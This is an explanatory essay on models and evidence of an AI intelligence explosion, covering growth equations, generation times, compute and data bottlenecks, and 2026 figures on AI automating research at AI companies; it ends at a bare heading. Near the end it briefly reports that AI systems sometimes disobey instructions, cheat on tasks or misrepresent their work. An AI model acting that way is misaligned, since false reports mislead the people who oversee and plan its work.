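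The curve itself was a serious proposal, and it is very close to the solution of the growth equation with p equal to 2. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that shows how such an exponent could arise. More people produce more inventions, and inventions allow the land to feed more people. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, so the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population.

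A simple test for this kind of growth is to plot 1/N over time, where N is the population. If dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant, then 1/N falls along a straight line, and the singularity is the date at which the line reaches zero. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, made this plot with modern data. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030, four years after von Foerster's date. Before 1700, growth followed a much slower curve, and after 2000 the points bend away from zero. Yakovenko expects the population to peak at about 8.2 billion around 2030 and then fall, though that too is an extrapolation from a fitted curve.

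Estimates of when the population left von Foerster's path differ. Sandberg gives 1970, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections began to go wrong around 1993. The reason is clearer. As Cohen put it, von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. Inventions continued but no longer led to more births, which broke the loop.

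Sandberg points out that physicists use the equations of gravity even though these contain singularities too. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits before it reaches infinity. He also found that few people, if any, thought infinite progress plausible, and Ord, writing 17 years later, is not sure that anyone in the field believes in it. The dispute about AI is over how far the steep part of the curve would go before other factors became dominant.

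### Computers that speed up their own improvement

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave one of the first mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. Ord retells it in a simplified form. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers then take over the work. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. The total is

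2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and at the end of them both speed and research labour would be infinite.

The original model is less abrupt, because AI systems join a community of human computer scientists whose number stays constant. Let c be the effective size of the whole community, starting at 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Money spent on AI at a rate R enlarges the community, so dc/dt = Rx. The larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper, so d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c, where the constant makes computing power per dollar double every four years as long as c stays at 1. Together, the two equations give

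dc/dt = 0.1733(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates and growth behaves as it does when p is 2. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy AI capacity equal to that of the entire human community, and Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Spending 100 times less makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from AI systems making their own successors cheaper.

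Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and claimed only that a hundredfold growth of the community within the 11 years was very likely. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. Earlier cost reductions had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He thought several technologies already in sight could cut costs by several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

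An earlier model, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), shows how little warning such a process might give. In the model, people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each addition multiplies the speed of the next computers. At first computers contribute almost nothing, and speed follows an ordinary exponential. If speed doubles every two years at this human pace, it is only 5% above the old trend almost nine years before the singularity, and 58% above it less than three years before, which a forecaster could easily mistake for luck. A long record of steady exponential progress is therefore weak evidence that no explosion is coming. Moravec thought his assumption that every addition multiplies speed was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, but several weaker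 versions of the assumption also led to a singularity.

### Improvement in steps

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each small improvement to an AI system immediately made it better at research. In practice, developers have to train a new model, or design and manufacture a new chip, before it can contribute to the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are too short to matter, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

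If each pass through the loop adds the square of the current capability, A, the continuous version of the rule is dA/dt = A². Starting from A = 1, this goes to infinity after one unit of time. In discrete steps, A instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows as fast as a double exponential but is finite after every step. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many steps, which would never finish if each took the same time.

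The time that one trip takes is the generation time, by analogy with populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. Ord lets it vary from one trip to the next, writing Tₙ for the time of the nth trip and Aₙ for the capability at the end of it. He then proves that a finite-time singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
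2. The capability Aₙ grows without bound as n increases.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many stages of a race. The proof is short. If the first condition fails, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, A is still finite on that date. If the second condition fails, there is some level that A never passes. If both hold, all the trips finish before a fixed date, and A passes each level during one of them, so it has passed every level before that date.

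A minimum generation time rules out a mathematical singularity, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If each generation takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and 52 finite improvements give a finite result, however large each one is. If every generation multiplied capability by a thousand, capability would grow by a factor of at most 10^156 in a year, which is enormous but finite.

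Ord illustrates how independent the conditions are with two imaginary loops. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. In the second, the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. If A starts at 1 in both, the first loop reaches a number with 620 digits after four trips, in a little over two units of time, while the second reaches only about 500 after a hundred units. Yet the first never has a singularity, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit, whereas the second passes every level before time 100.6. For the first hundred units, anyone watching would have been far more alarmed by the first loop, so a finite-time singularity is a poor measure of how fast or how dangerous a process is.

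Solomonoff's loop, in the simplified form, meets both conditions, because its generation times of 2, 1 and ½ years and so on add up to 4. But the first condition is demanding. The eleventh doubling would have to take about 17 hours and the twentieth about two minutes, including the time to design, make and deploy the new chips. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can already redesign the software around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

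Doubling times are easier to measure than generation times, but a falling doubling time does not show that a singularity is coming. If the steps get larger and larger while the generation time stays fixed, the doubling time falls towards zero without a singularity. Rising growth rates are similarly ambiguous. In Ord's example, a measure A grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The standard equation would suggest an exponent above 1 and an approaching singularity, but if the pattern continued, A would grow only as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise about 1,300-fold in the first year but would not reach infinity at any finite date.

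Measurements over a limited period cannot distinguish the two kinds of growth with certainty, because both the integral and the sum of generation times depend on what happens all the way to infinity. Ord considers exponents above 1 over some range to be only limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that regulators might require leading developers to report their generation times.

As Ord acknowledges, the theorem has the same limitation as other results about infinity. A loop whose generation time falls for years before reaching a minimum may look just like a singular one until then, and the proof does not show how high capability would be by that point.

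### From human pace to machine pace

A minimum generation time also affects the shape of an explosion. Ord finds it plausible that each trip would improve AI by a roughly constant percentage. Growth then depends on how many trips fit into a year. With a gain of 10% per trip, capability over one year rises 10% if each trip takes a year, more than triples if each takes a month, and grows 142-fold if each takes a week.

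On this assumption, Ord describes an explosion in phases. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. An equation with p above 1 might describe this period well. Once the work is fully automated and the generation time cannot fall further, growth becomes exponential again, but at the much faster pace of machines. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

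AI systems could reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data before they reach the limit of what any mind could achieve. Writers who assume that an explosion ends in near-omniscience have skipped the question of where the ceiling lies. Ord presents the four phases as a scenario and notes that other assumptions about the gain per trip would produce other curves. If each trip added a fixed amount, for example, the machine-paced phase would be a straight line.

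### What the choice of measure can hide

All of this assumes that A measures something meaningful. A change of scale can make exponential progress look linear, as with chess ratings, and taking the logarithm of A can likewise make faster-than-exponential growth look ordinary. But it cannot remove a finite-time singularity, because if A passes every level by some date, so does log A. Ord regards this as good news for modellers, who can test for a singularity without first choosing between a measure and its logarithm.

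A measure with a maximum is different. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of some set of tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. An engineer might prefer to record its mean time between failures, counted here as the average number of tasks per mistake. This is 10 at first, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten, when the system makes no mistakes. These are the numbers in the bottom row of the table at the start of this section, multiplied by ten and with months in place of years. The same improvement is therefore steady when measured as the percentage of tasks done correctly, until it reaches 100%, but follows the growth equation with p equal to 2, up to its singularity, when measured as mean time between failures.

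The infinity in the tenth month means only that the system has become perfectly reliable at one set of tasks. It may be no better than before at anything else. Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it comes from their choice of measure and disappears when they choose a different one. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the edge of the hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact, unlike the singularity at the centre. Ord's warning applies to the time horizon published by the evaluator METR, a widely used measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures.

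An AI system's efficiency could in principle grow to infinity while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking. With unlimited computing power, it could solve many problems, but Ord doubts that current methods would let it excel at work whose quality no program can check.

Progress could still be dangerously fast without a singularity. Ord's example is a constant speed-up, which doesn't change the shape of the growth curve. If human researchers would double the capability of AI every year, and automation made the same research go ten times as fast, capability would double ten times a year, increasing about a thousandfold.

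## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of an intelligence explosion as a fraction. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the effort put into improving it (optimization power) divided by its resistance to improvement (recalcitrance). Effort rises as AI systems take over AI research, but resistance may rise too, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The loop speeds up only while effort grows faster than resistance.

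Most attempts to estimate this fraction concern a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code drive progress while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that each year chips improve 1.5-fold for the same money, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make about a tenfold yearly increase, but a software explosion would have to rely on the algorithmic gains alone. Researchers focus on a software explosion because companies can use better software in research almost immediately, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

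### Effort against resistance

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from Jones's research equation. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Without its constant, the equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the effective amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate in the form of Bostrom's fraction:

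(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

After full automation, E rises in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if the returns to research effort (r = λ/β) exceed 1, as in Ord's derivation.

Chan and colleagues assume that better software raises the effective number of AI researchers proportionally. This is easy to justify when the software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. But some improvements make each system more capable without reducing the computing power it needs. For those, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they call potentially questionable.

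Past growth rates give an estimate of r. If software efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate, E^λ and A^β must have grown at the same rate, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubled every year and efficiency quadrupled, r would be 2.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates r in three subfields, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. The intervals for computer vision and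 reinforcement learning include values at which the loop would fade.

Counting papers misses ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a technique inspired largely by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, this puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

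The bias could be in either direction. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic research, which has grown more slowly than the companies, would raise r. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the apparent improvement in software may come from bigger computers. If so, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

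To see what the central estimates imply, Chan and colleagues averaged them across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency from software alone. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

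4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The infinite series sums to 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The model therefore predicts infinitely good software less than two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Some factor missing from the equation must prevent this, but the equation does not show whether that factor would take effect after month 17 or long before it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down in this limit, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

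The first nine doublings are much more believable than the later ones. They improve software about 500-fold, which would take a little over 40 months even at today's pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could rise by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching effective limits. Even the low end, a millionfold gain, takes 20 doublings. In the 17-month model, the twentieth lasts less than a day, but a single large training run can now take three months or more.

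The date also depends on the inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas the usual model caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months. If software efficiency only triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold pace arrives after 29 months instead of the original 17. These changes only delay the acceleration, but an r below 1 would prevent it.

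### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers, human or automated, need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory gained a million excellent researchers but no more computers, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, careful thought can make up for scarce experiments, for instance by choosing better ones. When σ is below 1, extra thought eventually achieves almost nothing without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what runaway growth requires in each case if hardware stays fixed. In terms of r and β, their conditions are:

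| Elasticity σ | What runaway growth requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's share of research input |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because, if it held, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any automation. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share at about a third, so r would have to exceed 3 in the middle case, and all their central estimates of r are well below that.

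A σ below 1 still allows a large one-off acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. A great deal could happen before progress slowed again as ideas got harder to find.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model σ was 2.58, which means cognitive work can easily replace computing. A second model assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and there σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable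 from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because computing became cheaper while an experiment near the size of the largest models became more expensive.

The data cannot show which of them is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define these categories differently, and a wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio were constant. If it changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong.

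Better algorithms do not automatically remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. A reliable way to predict from a small experiment what will work in a large model would help. Researchers can already do some of this, but Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise the possibility that companies found so many improvements of this kind because they expected their computing power to keep growing. If so, researchers with fixed hardware might look for other kinds and find them.

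To test this directly, Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment that gives researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compares how much they discover. As a much cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Data to learn from

Developers trained earlier language models mainly on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems that surpass them.

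In mathematics and programming, models now produce their own training data by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In biology, measuring the result may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data might therefore slow progress in fields that need evidence from the physical world but leave the feedback loop intact.

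Researchers disagree about how much past software progress came from better data, a question Ho and Whitfill list among the most important to study. If most of it did, r may be a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve by inventing algorithms. Controlled experiments could separate the effects of data and algorithms by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data. Developers could also publish what they spend on data, for which there are hardly any public estimates.

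### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 90% of the work of a research project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the project takes a tenth of the time, and no further improvement in the AI's part can shorten it. Economists call the slow steps weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models in which weak links keep automation from causing explosive growth, beginning with one by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in 2017.

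However, that ceiling on the speed-up rises as the human share of the work falls, from 10-fold at 10% to 100-fold at 1%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. The model also lets a richer economy pay for more research, so the result is weaker evidence of what software progress could do alone.

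In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies the same reasoning to software when hardware is fixed. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks, so doing a familiar task better also counts as efficiency.

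An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the automated workforce does not grow, and the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

Each part has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. If longer tasks are always harder for AI, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work on METR's tasks. Tadepalli attributes just under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to larger training runs.

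When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency condition failed in another 37%, and only the capability condition failed in 7%. The 49% depends on input ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and on a model that leaves out computing power for experiments, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The model also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks.

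The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since it held in 80% of the draws. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion. Companies could provide that rate by reporting how much computing their best models need each year to do a fixed set of tasks equally well. For capability, the most useful record would be a list of research tasks showing when AI became able to do each. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals.

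### Long training runs

Extra researchers cannot do much to shorten a three-month training run, so training may set a minimum time between AI generations. That limit would rule out a mathematical singularity but still allow very fast growth.

Developers can shorten the wait in two ways. They can keep improving a finished model with further training and better tools, without retraining it from scratch. They can also use more efficient algorithms to reach the same capability in less time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that runs could keep getting shorter as progress accelerated. In a small early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. But developers may instead use an efficiency gain to train a larger model, which would keep the run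 as long as before.

Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much the loop would be slowed by long processes. Developers could provide such evidence by recording how long each run took and how much of each model's improvement came from work done after the run.

### Too many researchers at once

The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and full automation could abruptly enlarge that workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

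The standard equation assumes that each doubling of such a workforce speeds up research by the same proportion, without limit. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory with twice the workers and machines can at least make twice as many goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. Trammell argues that the gain from a larger workforce depends on whether people can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test each improvement before they know what to try next.

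Better tools can raise this limit. An accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents plays a similar role in AI research. According to Trammell, the outcome depends on how fast such tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition on r still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they only keep up with the technology, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

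AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share their full records. But copies of one model also share its biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still expects automated research to be much faster than human research and thinks an explosion is probable, but he argues that past growth rates alone cannot establish that one will happen, or when.

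There is hardly any evidence on how quickly the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly repeat others' work, and whether better coordination software raises that limit.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

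Another approach is to ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough today to sustain acceleration despite these constraints. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems can accelerate AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training hardware. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this state, which may also be temporary. For instance, if the code that runs a model already uses half of its chips' capacity, perfecting that code can double efficiency, but no further gains are possible from that source.

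Their test traces one improvement around the loop. They assume that research effort and software efficiency have both tripled each year, so r is 1, meaning that doubling efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

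Anthropic's leading model gained 16 points on the index after February 2025, and staff surveyed for a report in April 2026 said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly, that is a compounding productivity gain of about 9% per point, which is the best available figure. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the effect, and even a true fourfold gain on people's own tasks would raise total research effort by less than fourfold, so they conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining.

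However, an average over more than a year can hide a recent change. Productivity would also have quadrupled if each of the first eight points had raised it by 3.4% and each of the last eight by 15%, and in that case the loop would have just reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point has been growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

They also warn that such an acceleration could be narrow. AI systems might become far better at optimising algorithms and other work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at everything else. Those skills are enough for the feedback loop, but not for the Singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires broader abilities.

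Randomised trials inside AI companies could replace the survey answers by measuring how much more research people complete with each new model. The companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. However, Cunningham and colleagues could not find any company's figure for spending on running AI researchers.

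## How much of AI research AI already does

Besides survey answers, the evidence that appeared in 2026 includes AI companies' counts of code, their ratings of how much of their research AI led, and unreleased models' scores, which the companies showed to outsiders. Most of the figures come from the companies, and few measure the pace of AI progress directly.

### Code and research at Anthropic and OpenAI

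Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Their share had been in the low single digits until February 2025, when Anthropic released the agent Claude Code. Both figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat until 2025, and it rose faster in 2026 as models began to work on their own for longer.

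Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The company is unlikely to have given someone four years for this, so counting the fixes as four years of extra research would overstate the gain.

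Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. This is the easiest kind of research to automate because the goal and the score are fixed in advance. Research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

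A more open-ended project that April tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

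To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had gone wrong, the improvement between models is more informative than the 64%.

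The broadest figure appeared that September in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% or less about half a year earlier. "Led" means Claude did the work with only high-level human supervision. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

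OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) set March 2028 as the company's target for a full automated researcher. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. That would be three quarters of the total, far above Anthropic's 26%, but much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. OpenAI's count includes days an agent spends on a task planned by a researcher, even though the agent isn't leading the work.

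OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. It expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments. In a November update, OpenAI added a measure of agent use relative to the cost of human labour. This is close to the spending data that Cunningham and colleagues had looked for but not found.

### The length of task a model can finish

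METR's time horizon allows comparisons between companies. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The main figure is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that the 80% horizon is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

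In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Anthropic gives the recent doubling time as about four months, down from seven. The horizon grows eightfold in a year at the faster rate, compared with 3.3-fold at the slower one. If the faster trend continued from 12 hours, the horizon would be 96 hours a year later, or more than two working weeks. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

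The measure is also running out of tasks long enough to test new models. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within months, it could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what it could measure. Even if 16 hours were correct, the model would fail half the tasks of that length, so someone could not simply leave it alone for two working days. The tasks also have clear criteria for success, so an agent can check its own work as it goes.

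### How well models predict text

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". Repeating this for n tokens gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and

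loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. Labs rarely share such records. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform common safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that loss fell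 by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gave the correct token rose by 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of training runs, would have suggested a slowdown.

Automated research is one possible explanation, but gw (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, offers a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it could not use before. The timing fits, and gw regards this as the default explanation.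 Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The loop could therefore speed up without any change in this curve, and if gw is right, the curve could steepen even if the loop stayed the same.

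### Test scores and usable work

SWE-bench, a standard programming test, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report and asks for a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. But Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Parker Whitfill and others, which found that the people who maintain the code would not accept many of the changes that pass SWE-bench.

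A high score can also hide less regular failures. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and cannot complete some tasks at all, so people have to step in. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A false report about one experiment can also mislead the people who plan the next.

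### From more code to faster progress

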